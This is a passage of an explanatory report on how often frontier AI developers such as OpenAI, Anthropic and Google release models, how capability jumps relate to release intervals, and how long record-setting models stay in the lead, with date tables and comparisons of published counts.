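# Release intervals and capability gains of frontier AI models, 2018 to 2026

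## What counts as a release, a generation and a capability jump?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available when it appears. Nearly all frontier models are large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and can then answer questions, write software or work through longer tasks. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, released its first GPT model in June 2018. By 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several others were each releasing new models several times a year, sometimes within days of one another. Anthropic launched its latest model one week before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026).

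A busy release schedule is easy to misread because the interval between releases can shrink while the yearly gain in capability stays the same. The yearly gain can also rise while each new model seems a smaller improvement than the last.

The distinction matters because developers who release step by step say they apply lessons from each model to the next. OpenAI, for example, wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it wanted to learn from an early preview whether its safeguards constrained misuse and whether legitimate users could still do their normal work. The release interval limits how much anyone can learn before the next model arrives.

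### From training to release

In pretraining, the developer of a frontier model feeds a neural network an enormous body of text and adjusts the network's internal parameters so that it predicts the next piece of text more accurately. This usually takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of information but follows instructions poorly. In post-training, the developer trains it further using examples of good answers, human ratings and, much more heavily since late 2024, reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to a correct solution. Staff then use and test the model inside the company. Often the developer next gives selected outsiders limited access. At general release, any customer (or any customer on certain paid plans) can use the model.

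One pretrained model can yield several releases, because a developer can post-train the same base more than once, with new data or for a new purpose, and sell each result under its own name. A developer can also make two products from one model without further training. According to OpenAI's safety documentation (2026), GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, with a setting that uses extra computing power on each question in parallel. The earlier o3 and o3-pro also shared one underlying model, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026).

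A product can also change while its name stays the same. In January 2026 OpenAI shortened the default time GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on a question. It also shortened the "Extended" setting by mistake, and restored that setting on 4 February. Release counts miss such updates because they carry no new name, but a researcher who tested the model in December and again in January may have tested two different configurations.

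A model's release is the date on which people outside the developer can first use it, not counting testers the developer engages to examine it beforehand. Some models have more than one plausible date. OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in its own products on 5 February 2026 and opened it to outside programmers on 24 February through its API, which lets other companies' software call the model. The gap between product launch and API access was one day for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6 had a limited preview from 26 June, which OpenAI says it restricted to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request, and a general release on 9 July. The interval between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 is therefore 64 days if limited access counts as a release and 77 days if it doesn't. A released model can also be withdrawn. Thurrott, a technology news site, reported that the US government had recently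 forced Anthropic to disable its most advanced models to limit foreign access.

### Four ways to count one family

A flagship release is one that a developer presents as its most capable general model, which leaves out smaller and cheaper variants. A record-setting release is one that scores higher on a given measure than every earlier model from any developer. Two measures provide most of the evidence on frontier progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score that Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates for each model from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models). Its scale sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. The time horizon, measured by the evaluation organisation METR, is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled human needs to do the task.

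The GPT-5 family shows how much the definition matters. The table covers the eleven months from GPT-5 (7 August 2025) to the general release of GPT-5.6 Sol (9 July 2026). It combines the dated entries in OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) with Epoch AI's ECI scores and release dates as of 1 September 2026. The averages are calculated from the dates.

| What one counts | Members of the GPT-5 family | Number | Average interval |
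|---|---|---|---|
| Every separately named model in the API | All sizes, plus the Pro and Codex versions | 22 models on 12 dates | 31 days between dates |
| Flagship releases | GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2, 5.4, 5.5, 5.6 Sol | 6 | 67 days |
| Record-setting releases on ECI | GPT-5, 5 Pro, 5.2 Pro, 5.3 Codex, 5.4 Pro, 5.5 Pro | 6 | 52 days |
| Generations | GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 1 | none |

The flagship list and the record list are equally long but have only GPT-5 in common. Three times, OpenAI launched a Pro version on the same day as the flagship, and the Pro version took the record. GPT-5.1 scored 149.6, slightly below GPT-5. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1, behind both GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5, the Anthropic model that had taken the lead a month earlier with 162.5.

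Both lists are somewhat uncertain. The flagship list depends on how a company words its announcements. OpenAI used "flagship" for GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.6 Sol, but called GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 "frontier" models. GPT-5.3-Codex is arguably a seventh flagship, since OpenAI sold it as a coding model but also credited it with general-purpose intelligence. The record list depends on margins that can be smaller than the measurement error. GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by 0.3 points, while Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for its score runs from 148.9 to 152.5. No model in Anthropic's Claude 4 line, from Opus 4 in May 2025 to Opus 4.8 a year later, set a record, largely because of near misses and bad timing. Claude Opus 4.6 missed the record by 0.09 points in February 2026. Epoch AI also refits the whole index as new results come in, which shifts older scores slightly, so a narrow record could disappear in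 a later edition.

Studies differ in which releases they count. *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) counts 67 flagship releases from seven developers between March 2023 and July 2026. It excludes image, video and embedding models and treats models that one company launched on the same day as a single release. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) runs its analysis on record-setting models and again on "named releases", meaning the main numbered models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind without minor variants.

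Release intervals also depend on which developers are counted. If seven companies each release a flagship every 56 days, on evenly staggered dates, a new flagship appears every 8 days across the whole field. If seven more companies join on the same schedule, the field's interval can fall to 4 days even though no company releases more often. A release interval is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it covers one developer, all developers or only record-setting models.

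A generation is the step between two whole-number versions in one developer's line, such as GPT-4 to GPT-5. OpenAI uses the word more loosely. When it introduced the names Sol, Terra and Luna for its three model sizes, it said that the number before the name identifies the generation. By that definition, GPT-5 through GPT-5.6 are seven generations in eleven months. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had historically used about a hundred times more computing power to train each new whole-number generation, but GPT-5 broke that pattern. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5*, GPT-5.5, a decimal version, was the first full retraining in over a year. If that is right, OpenAI released GPT-5 through GPT-5.4 without fully retraining the base model.

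Whole-number generations are still useful for long comparisons, because each spans enough time for gains to show clearly. Epoch AI compared GPT-4 and GPT-5 with their whole-number predecessors and found dramatic improvements both times. It used benchmarks that were widely cited in each period and that the earlier model struggled with, which makes a large gain almost certain. OpenAI has since reached the next whole number, and had added GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol to its API by 18 November 2026, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

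### How jump, rate and interval fit together

A capability jump is the difference on a stated measure between a model and its predecessor. One has to name the predecessor as well as the measure. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 the ECI score rose by 2.2 points, and from GPT-5.4 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro it rose by 3.2. Anyone who sets the ordinary GPT-5.4 against GPT-5.5 Pro gets 5.2 points, and 3.0 of them come from the Pro setting, which involved no further training. (All these scores carry margins of error of two points or more on either side, so the differences are rough.)

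The rate of progress is capability gained per unit of calendar time, however many releases it is spread over. The three quantities obey a simple relation:

capability jump = rate of progress × release interval

The rate in this formula is the average over the interval. For example, suppose a developer's best models improve by 12 points a year on an index.

| Rate of progress | Release interval | Releases per year | Jump per release | Gain over the year |
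|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 points a year | 12 months | 1 | 12 points | 12 points |
| 12 points a year | 6 months | 2 | 6 points | 12 points |
| 12 points a year | 3 months | 4 | 3 points | 12 points |
| 24 points a year | 3 months | 4 | 6 points | 24 points |

At a constant rate of progress, halving the release interval from six months to three halves the jump from 6 points to 3 and leaves the year's gain at 12. The last row has the same 6-point jump as the second, but progress there is twice as fast. A user who only compares each new model with the previous one would see jumps of the same size in both cases, and would need the release dates to tell them apart.

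This is probably why people can feel both that models arrive constantly and that not much changes. *GPT-5 and the arc of progress*, an Interconnects newsletter article on the launch of GPT-5, attributes a sense of slow progress on evaluations to releases becoming so frequent and each step smaller. Segreto gives the opposite warning, that if companies released a model every week and each added next to nothing, only the news coverage would have accelerated.

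Individual releases vary around this relation. The five flagship steps from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol changed the ECI score by −0.4, 3.7, 3.2, 2.2 and 2.4 points. The total was 11.1 points in 336 days, or 12 points a year. At that rate, the average interval of 67 days gives the average jump of 2.2 points. A single step can differ from the average, and the first was slightly negative, because a developer may release a model for its speed or conversational style and still present it as the flagship.

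Subtraction makes sense on ECI because Epoch AI built the index as a linear scale, on which 10 points should in theory mean as much at 100 as at 140. Time horizons grow by multiplication, so there the jump is a ratio and the rate is a doubling time, the calendar time in which the time horizon of the best models doubles. The relation becomes:

ratio of new to old time horizon = 2^(release interval ÷ doubling time)

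If the doubling time were six months, a developer that released every six months would double the time horizon with each model, for example from two hours to four. A developer that released every three months would also get from two hours to four in six months, but each model would multiply the time horizon by only about 1.4, with the first reaching about two hours and fifty minutes.

The best public model's score stays flat between releases while the developer's internal work continues to improve, so the public record rises in steps below the internal one. Suppose the invented developer again improves by a steady 12 points a year, and each model matches its internal work on the day of release. With one release a year, the public model trails the internal work by 0 to 12 points, or 6 on average. With four releases a year, it trails by 0 to 3 points, or 1.5 on average. Switching from yearly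 to quarterly releases therefore gives the average public score a one-time lift of 4.5 points, although the underlying rate of improvement hasn't changed. A curve through the daily public scores would bend upwards during the switch. To guard against this, one version of Epoch AI's analysis draws straight lines between successive record-setting models instead of holding the score flat until the next one appears.

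## How long do developers wait between releases?

OpenAI's whole-number models are the longest series from any developer. The intervals between them grew from eight months to almost three years, then fell to about thirteen months.

| Model | Date | Days since the previous one | What appeared on that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 11 June 2018 | – | Paper, code and model |
| GPT-2 | 14 February 2019 | 248 | Paper and a small version of the model |
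| GPT-3 | 28 May 2020 | 469 | Paper only |
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 1,020 | Product |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 877 | Product |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 392 | Product, opened in stages |

The GPT-3 date belongs to a paper. OpenAI let the first outside programmers try the model two weeks later, on 11 June 2020, in a private test of its API. The GPT-2 date is also doubtful, because OpenAI held back the full model until 5 November 2019, citing the risk of misuse. If one counts from the day outsiders could first use each full model, the five intervals become 512, 219, 1,006, 877 and 392 days. The steady lengthening from GPT-1 to GPT-3 then disappears. The long wait for GPT-4 and the shortening since then appear on either set of dates. (Segreto puts the wait between GPT-3 and GPT-4 at 29 months, but the dates make it more than 33.)

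These intervals also depend on how OpenAI names its models. During the 1,020 days before GPT-4, OpenAI released GPT-3.5, the model it used to launch ChatGPT in November 2022. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called GPT-6 Astra a "generational leap", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A company that wants to make that claim has a reason to use a new whole number.

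### The three leading developers

Flagship releases, listed here from GPT-4 onwards, give a more even series.

| OpenAI flagship | Date | Days since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | – |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 426 |
| o1 | 5 December 2024 | 206 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 132 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 113 |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November 2025 | 97 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 29 |
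| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 84 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | 77 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 56 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 75 |

Some of these dates and the choice of flagships are debatable. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024 and the full model to ChatGPT subscribers on 5 December, but Epoch AI dates o1 to 17 December, when it reached the API. GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) and GPT-4.5 (February 2025) could also count as flagships. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates* (Goldman, 2026) puts GPT-5.5 six weeks after GPT-5.4, but the dates are exactly seven weeks apart. GPT-6.1 came only in the smaller Sol and Terra sizes, so the next flagship after GPT-6 Astra was GPT-6.2 Astra, which *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) dates to 17 November.

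From GPT-4 to GPT-5, OpenAI released a flagship every 219 days on average, or every 146 days if GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4.5 are included. From GPT-5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the average was 67 days. Most of the shortening had happened by late 2025, since the first three intervals after GPT-5 averaged 70 days and the last four averaged 64, a difference far smaller than the usual variation between intervals.

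Anthropic's release intervals are harder to interpret because the company changed its product line. Opus was its largest model size until June 2026, when the company added a larger one, Claude Fable.

| Anthropic model | Date | Days since the previous one in its line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 March 2024 | – |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 444 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 75 |
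| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 111 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 42 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | 57 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | 60 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | 84 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | 69 |

Anthropic took 444 days to follow Claude 3 Opus with Opus 4, but the wait for a better model was shorter. In between, it released Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, medium-sized models that outperformed Claude 3 Opus.

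The Opus interval has shortened since 2025, from an average of 82 days over the four steps after Opus 4 to 53 days over the three most recent. If one puts Opus and Fable in a single list, the change looks larger. Anthropic released a model from one line or the other every 40 days between February and November 2026. But after June an Opus model was no longer Anthropic's most capable, and so no longer a flagship. A strict flagship list runs from Opus 4 through Opus 4.8 and then continues with the three Fable models. Its average interval is 67 days, the same as OpenAI's over nearly the same period. (Adding Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic promoted heavily in September 2025, would bring it down to 60.)

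Google's intervals are longer and more irregular. The table leaves out its smaller and cheaper Flash models.

| Google model | Date | Days since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 | 6 December 2023 | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15 February 2024 (limited access) | 71 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 5 February 2025 (experimental) | 356 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 (experimental) | 48 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 238 |
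| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 93 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026 (limited access) | 223 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 October 2026 (limited access) | 28 |

The intervals show no trend. Three waits of more than seven months each came before a new whole-number version, and a much shorter wait followed each time. The last interval is uncertain. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, but *Google launches Gemini 4 Carbon with focus on coding, cybersecurity* (The New Indian Express) puts Argon's launch only two weeks before Carbon's, perhaps because it counts from wider access. Carbon went first to a selected group of cybersecurity professionals, and *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced general availability on 10 November.

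Sources often disagree slightly on release dates, even for well-documented models. Evertune's *AI Model Release Dashboard*, a vendor's list, dates Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro one day earlier than the tables here do. A day hardly matters when a developer releases every two months, but it matters more across the whole field, where the average interval can be under a week.

### Published counts

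Several people have counted releases across developers, and their results differ by more than a factor of ten. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026) has the largest careful count, with 223 releases by ten developers from June 2018 to July 2026. Keenable's software generated the report automatically at a user's request, using dates from a release tracker on mehmetbaykar.com. Keenable says it does not verify such reports, so the totals depend on the accuracy of the tracker and of the software's reading of it.

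Segreto compiled his list of 67 flagship releases from provider announcements and a published timeline. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, wrote that if AI could improve itself even slightly, developers with this ability should ship faster, and that only Anthropic and OpenAI appeared to be doing so. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) tested this remark. Mark Sullivan (2026), a journalist at the American business magazine *Fast Company*, compared the two companies' flagship intervals in the first and second halves of 2026. *A new flagship every 6 days on average* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet Xinzhiyuan, gave the same totals as Sullivan and also covered Chinese developers.

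| Count | What it includes | Developers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keenable | Public frontier language models, without fine-tuned, image or audio models | 10 | One every 17.4 days in 2023, 6.6 in 2024, 4.3 in 2025 |
| Segreto | Flagship text and reasoning models | 7 | One every 38 days in 2023, 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025, 8 in early 2026 |
| SwiftAlerts | Flagships and major version changes | 5 | In the year to June 2026: Anthropic 6, OpenAI 5, Google 4, DeepSeek 2, Meta 0 |
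| Sullivan | Flagships in 2026, up to 22 September | 2 | Anthropic one every 46 days, then 26; OpenAI one every 46, then 51 |
| Xinzhiyuan | Flagships in 2026, up to 22 September | 2, then 12 | One every 19 days; one every 6 with Chinese developers |

Much of the spread in these intervals comes from how many developers are counted. Xinzhiyuan counted 14 flagships from OpenAI and Anthropic over 265 days. Adding at least 28 from ten Chinese developers cut the average interval from 19 days to about 6, without any change in OpenAI's or Anthropic's schedule. Segreto found the same effect in his data. His field-wide interval fell almost fivefold, from 38 days to 8, while OpenAI's fell from 103 days in 2024 to 52 in 2025 and 35 in early 2026, and Anthropic's fell from 116 to 55 to 29 over the same periods.

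Cheaper variants explain much of the rest. Segreto's figure of 35 days for OpenAI is half the 70-day average of the three flagship intervals that ended in the same period, so his list probably includes roughly twice as many OpenAI models. Sullivan counts eight flagships for Anthropic and six for OpenAI by 22 September, while the tables above list seven Opus and Fable models for Anthropic and four flagships for OpenAI. He must therefore have included some releases that a stricter rule would leave out, such as a Sonnet model or GPT-5.3-Codex.

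Without a strict rule for which releases to include, the counts become very large. AI Sustained's *Issue 003* (2026) reports that the tracker LLM Stats recorded 255 "frontier-class" releases in the first quarter of 2026, or nearly three a day. The tracker that Keenable used lists only 55 releases for the first seven months of that year. Very few of the 255 can have been at or near the highest capability available, so it seems best to ignore this figure when asking how fast the frontier moves.

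SwiftAlerts' rule is stricter in principle but hard to apply. SwiftAlerts says it excludes point releases to avoid rewarding "version-number inflation", yet its list includes GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Its finding that Anthropic and OpenAI are speeding up, while Google, Meta and DeepSeek are not, rests on 44 releases over three and a half years. Adding or removing one release in a year changes OpenAI's rate by a fifth. SwiftAlerts also reports a burst of releases from Google in the second quarter of 2026, so the two groups differ less clearly than its headline suggests. Both SwiftAlerts and Segreto report no frontier model from Meta after Llama 4 in April 2025. Meta released a successor, Muse Spark, in April 2026, so they either missed it or did not consider it a frontier model.

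### Are intervals still getting shorter?

The counts all show releases becoming much more frequent between 2023 and 2025, but they differ for 2026. Keenable counted eight releases from 2018 to 2022, then 21 in 2023, 55 in 2024 and 84 in 2025. It counted 55 up to July 2026, or about 94 over a full year. At that rate, the yearly total would grow about 12% in 2026, after growing 162% in 2024 and 53% in 2025.

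The venture investor Tomasz Tunguz similarly found no upward trend in the number of models the major developers released each month from November 2025. He used the model catalogue of Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. By contrast, Segreto's field-wide interval between releases kept shrinking, from 14 days in 2025 to 8 in early 2026.

The measured pace of releases depends heavily on which models are counted. By Sullivan's count, Anthropic nearly doubled its pace in the second half of 2026, while OpenAI slowed slightly. But he also found that the time between *wholly new* flagships hardly changed at either company during 2026. The tables above suggest the same for OpenAI, and for Anthropic once Fable replaces Opus at the top of the range. The leading developers' flagship intervals probably shortened sharply until late 2025 and have since stayed at around two months, with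 cheaper and intermediate models making up most of the extra releases.

Forecasts of daily releases look weak. Xinzhiyuan reports that a chart spread widely on X in September 2026, showing that OpenAI and Anthropic together had gone from releasing one model every 73 days in 2023 to one every 18 days in 2026. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, responded that at this rate there would be one a day by early 2027. But the interval had halved only twice in three years, and reaching one day would take a little over four more halvings, or about six years at the same pace. If he meant releases by all developers worldwide, they had already passed one a day under a broad enough definition of a release.

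### Why the intervals shortened

The simplest explanation is that developers now release work they used to save up, often as successive post-trained versions of one base model. Segreto thinks part of the last halving came from this change, which a company can make only once. The interval falls when the company switches to smaller steps, then stays there unless something else also speeds up. The flat OpenAI series since August 2025 fits this account well, as does the claim that OpenAI released GPT-5 through GPT-5.4 without fully retraining the base model.

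Developers also follow a strong model with several cheaper or specialised ones. OpenAI's list of releases includes GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September, GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. OpenAI's *Product News and Updates* adds GPT-6 Cyber, a model for cybersecurity work, on 5 November. GPT-6.2 followed on 17 November, giving OpenAI six release dates in 75 days, an average of one every 15 days, but only two flagships. OpenAI advertised GPT-6.1 Sol as having "near-Astra intelligence" at a fifth of Astra's standard API prices. A cheaper model like this can matter a great deal to customers without advancing the frontier.

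Anthropic sold one underlying model under two names, according to its announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. Counting product names instead of models would therefore give two releases on 9 November rather than one.

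Post-training alone cannot explain every short interval. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 49 days after GPT-5.4, even though it had apparently retrained the model from scratch. Pretraining, post-training and internal testing together usually take longer than that, so OpenAI almost certainly began work on GPT-5.5 before releasing GPT-5.4. At a large developer, one team can pretrain a model while another finishes its predecessor. A release interval is therefore a poor measure of how long a developer spent on a model. A company that took a year over each model could release one every two months by running six staggered projects.

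Journalists most often cite competition as the reason for short release intervals. Goldman linked the quick arrival of GPT-5.5 to the fight for enterprise customers. AFP's *OpenAI beefs up GPT models in AI race with Google* (2025) described GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released 23 days after Google's Gemini 3 Pro, in similar terms. Launch dates do cluster. AI Sustained notes that Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek's V4 models came out within nine days of each other in April 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI both released new models on 22 September.

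Clustering shows that companies watch each other's launch dates, but it is weak evidence that competition shortens the average interval. Suppose a developer plans a release every 70 days, and a rival's launch leads it to move all its later releases forward by ten days. The next interval is 60 days, but the ones after it are 70 days again. Competition can shorten intervals permanently only if it changes what a company is willing to release, for example by leading it to ship a smaller improvement now instead of waiting for a larger one. This is plausible, and would make competition one reason for the switch to smaller steps.

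Analysts whom Sullivan quoted gave other commercial motives. Arnal Dayaratna of the research firm IDC attributed any acceleration to a better understanding of what customers want and to pressure from developers of open models. Arun Chandrasekaran of Gartner, another research firm, said developers also time releases to protect market share, secure enterprise customers and shape investors' expectations.

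The last of these motives has become more pressing because both OpenAI and Anthropic intend to go public within the coming year. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the financial data company PitchBook, argued that before listing, each company must show that its spending on computing and research produces repeatable results rather than a single breakthrough. He also asked whether faster releases bring lasting revenue or just shorten each model's commercial life.

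The timing suggests that share offerings weren't a main cause of the shorter intervals. Most of the shortening happened in 2024 and 2025, before the offerings were close. By Sullivan's own count, OpenAI's interval then lengthened slightly in the second half of 2026, when the incentive should have been strongest. The offerings may still have influenced individual launch dates, or how heavily the companies promoted minor releases, but the case for their influence rests on analysts' opinions.

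The remaining proposed explanation for shorter release intervals is that AI now helps build its successors. Sullivan reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026 and collaborated in more than 90%. By mid-August, AI agents at OpenAI were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every human working day. SwiftAlerts describes a loop in which each model improves the tools engineers use to build the next one, which then arrives sooner.

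SwiftAlerts concedes that the release rate would rise in the same way if the cause were more funding, better management or a decision to ship more often. The timing also fits this explanation poorly. Xinzhiyuan puts Claude's leading share at under 1% in February 2026, when OpenAI's and Anthropic's flagship intervals had already fallen to roughly their present level. Less independent help, such as writing code under supervision, began earlier and may have contributed. But if AI help were now the main cause, the interval between wholly new flagships should be shrinking in 2026, and Sullivan found little change. Release dates cannot settle whether AI has made the research itself faster.

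Governments and safety measures have begun to delay some releases. GPT-5.6 spent 13 days with a small group of partners before general release. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) links the US government's request for this limited release to the growing power of recent models, which had led the Trump administration to reconsider its hands-off approach. Gemini 4 Carbon also took 13 days to go from limited to general access. Claude Fable 5 was unavailable to everyone for part of June 2026 and returned on 1 July, the day after the US government lifted its controls, according to the newsletter codingwithroby. These delays are short compared with the average interval of 67 days, but they are a larger share of it than of the 426 days OpenAI waited between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

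## How long does the best model stay the best?

GPT-4 had the highest ECI score of any model for 352 days after its release in March 2023, according to an analysis that Jaeho Lee of Epoch AI published on 2 July 2026. Lee counted 17 models that took the lead afterwards, up to June 2026, and the median one kept the lead for about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the longest lead of the 17, at 98 days.

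Epoch AI measures how long a model stays the best by counting the days from its record-setting release to the next one by any developer. This is a release interval that includes only record-setting models.

The table below uses Epoch AI's newer list, based on its data of 1 September 2026. Days are calculated from the release dates.

| Model | Developer | Took the lead | Days at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
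| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | 352 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | 40 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April version) | OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | 34 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 13 May 2024 | 38 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 84 |
| o1-mini | OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 96 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 17 December 2024 | 104 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 31 March 2025 | 16 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 55 |
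| o3-pro | OpenAI | 10 June 2025 | 58 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 61 |
| GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 7 October 2025 | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18 November 2025 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 56 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI | 5 February 2026 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 March 2026 | 49 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 23 April 2026 | 47 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | 84 by 1 September |

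Some of these figures depend on the choice of release date. Epoch AI now dates Gemini 2.5 Pro six days later than it did in July, which lengthens o1's lead from 98 days to 104. It also dates Claude 3 Opus four days before Anthropic launched it. GPT-4's long lead is less sensitive to small changes. GPT-4 Turbo missed the record by 0.2 points in January 2024. If it had set the record, GPT-4's lead would have been 317 days, still three times as long as any since.

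The end of GPT-5.5 Pro's lead is much less certain. In the July edition, Epoch AI named it the current leader, with a score of 161.3 to Claude Fable 5's 161.0. In the September edition, Fable 5 leads by 162.5 to 161.7. Besides its usual refitting of the scores, Epoch AI added seven benchmarks to the index in early July, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Either change could easily move a score by a point.

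Fable 5's lead probably ended in the first days of September, since Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on the 1st and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the 3rd. But Fable 5 was unavailable to everyone for part of June, when the best available model was GPT-5.5 Pro.

### Have leads become shorter?

The best model's lead has become much shorter since GPT-4, but not steadily. The average of the last five completed leads was 58 days at the end of 2024, 48 at the end of 2025 and 41 in June 2026. Fable 5's long lead that summer then raised the average to at least 53. Because one lead reversed more than half of the decline, five leads are too few to establish a trend. The three leads after GPT-4's, all in the first half of 2024, were shorter than the median lead since.

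Other measures give similar lengths. *The AI Colander* (Tunguz, 2026) puts the average at 41 days but doesn't explain the method. Aigazine, a secondary source, reports an analysis by LMArena in which the average leader keeps first place for about 35 days. LMArena is a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* explains the contrast with GPT-4 by saying that GPT-4 was an outlier that rivals needed a long time to match, and that competition has since become fiercer. Both explanations are plausible, but OpenAI's own schedule also mattered. It released its next flagship, GPT-4o, 426 days after GPT-4, which kept GPT-4 on top for longer.

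The Decoder writes that the lead has changed hands 17 times, but in eight of those changes OpenAI replaced one of its own models, so the leading company changed less often. Between the releases of Claude 3 Opus and Claude Fable 5, OpenAI had the leading model on 80% of days. Over this period, a model's lead lasted 52 days on average and a company's lasted 104.

There may have been several more changes since. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch AI's data, puts the frontier at 174 points and counts 12 changes between companies, compared with nine in the table above. But the page is undated and its GPT-4 score is four points lower than Epoch AI's, so the two counts may not be comparable.

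### Several developers releasing in parallel

If five developers each release a model every 60 days, a new model appears every 12 days on average. The average is the same whether they space their releases evenly or all launch in the same week.

Developers' release rates add together. A company that releases a model every 30 days and another that releases one every 60 together make three releases in 60 days, or one every 20. Each additional developer raises the total rate, so the interval between releases across the industry is always shorter than that of its fastest developer.

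Suppose that the five developers are equally good and that each improves by a steady 12 points a year on some index. If their releases are evenly spaced, every new model takes the lead and loses it 12 days later. It beats the previous leader by 0.4 points, the field's improvement over 12 days, but it beats its own predecessor, released 60 days earlier, by 2 points. If only one developer remained, the frontier would still rise by 12 points a year, but each new model would beat the previous leader by 2 points and lead for 60 days, five times as long, solely because there were fewer developers.

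Leads last longer than this because real developers aren't equally good. Suppose one company releases a model every 60 days and a rival is 1 point behind it, which is a month's progress at 12 points a year. The rival takes the lead only if it releases more than a month after the leader's latest model, and it keeps it until the leader's next release. A rival more than about 2 points behind never takes the lead, however often it releases.

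This helps explain why so few companies appear in the table. OpenAI made 13 of the 18 leading models, Anthropic three and Google two. Between 8 July and 13 August 2026, nine developers released 17 models that Epoch AI scored. The releases fell on 11 different dates, one every three or four days on average, but none of the models set a record. Claude Opus 5 came closest, 0.9 points short.

### The statistics of records

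Records become rare when nothing is improving. If one shuffled the release dates of ten models at random, the tenth to appear would have a one in ten chance of being the best so far, the ninth a one in nine chance, and so on. The expected number of records, counting the first model as one, is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*

for *n* models. That comes to 2.9 for ten models and 5.2 for a hundred. Epoch AI had scored 168 models released since January 2023 when Lee did his analysis. In random order they would be expected to produce about six records. The real order produced three times as many, so most of the lead changes reflect genuine progress.

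With steady progress, records keep coming. How often they come also depends on how many releases there are, even if the rate of progress stays the same. Suppose that models' scores scatter around a line that rises by 12 points a year, because some training runs turn out better than others. If the scatter follows a Gumbel distribution (a bell-shaped curve with a longer upper tail, often used for extreme values), the long-run chance that a release sets a record is

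1 − e^(−*d*/*b*)

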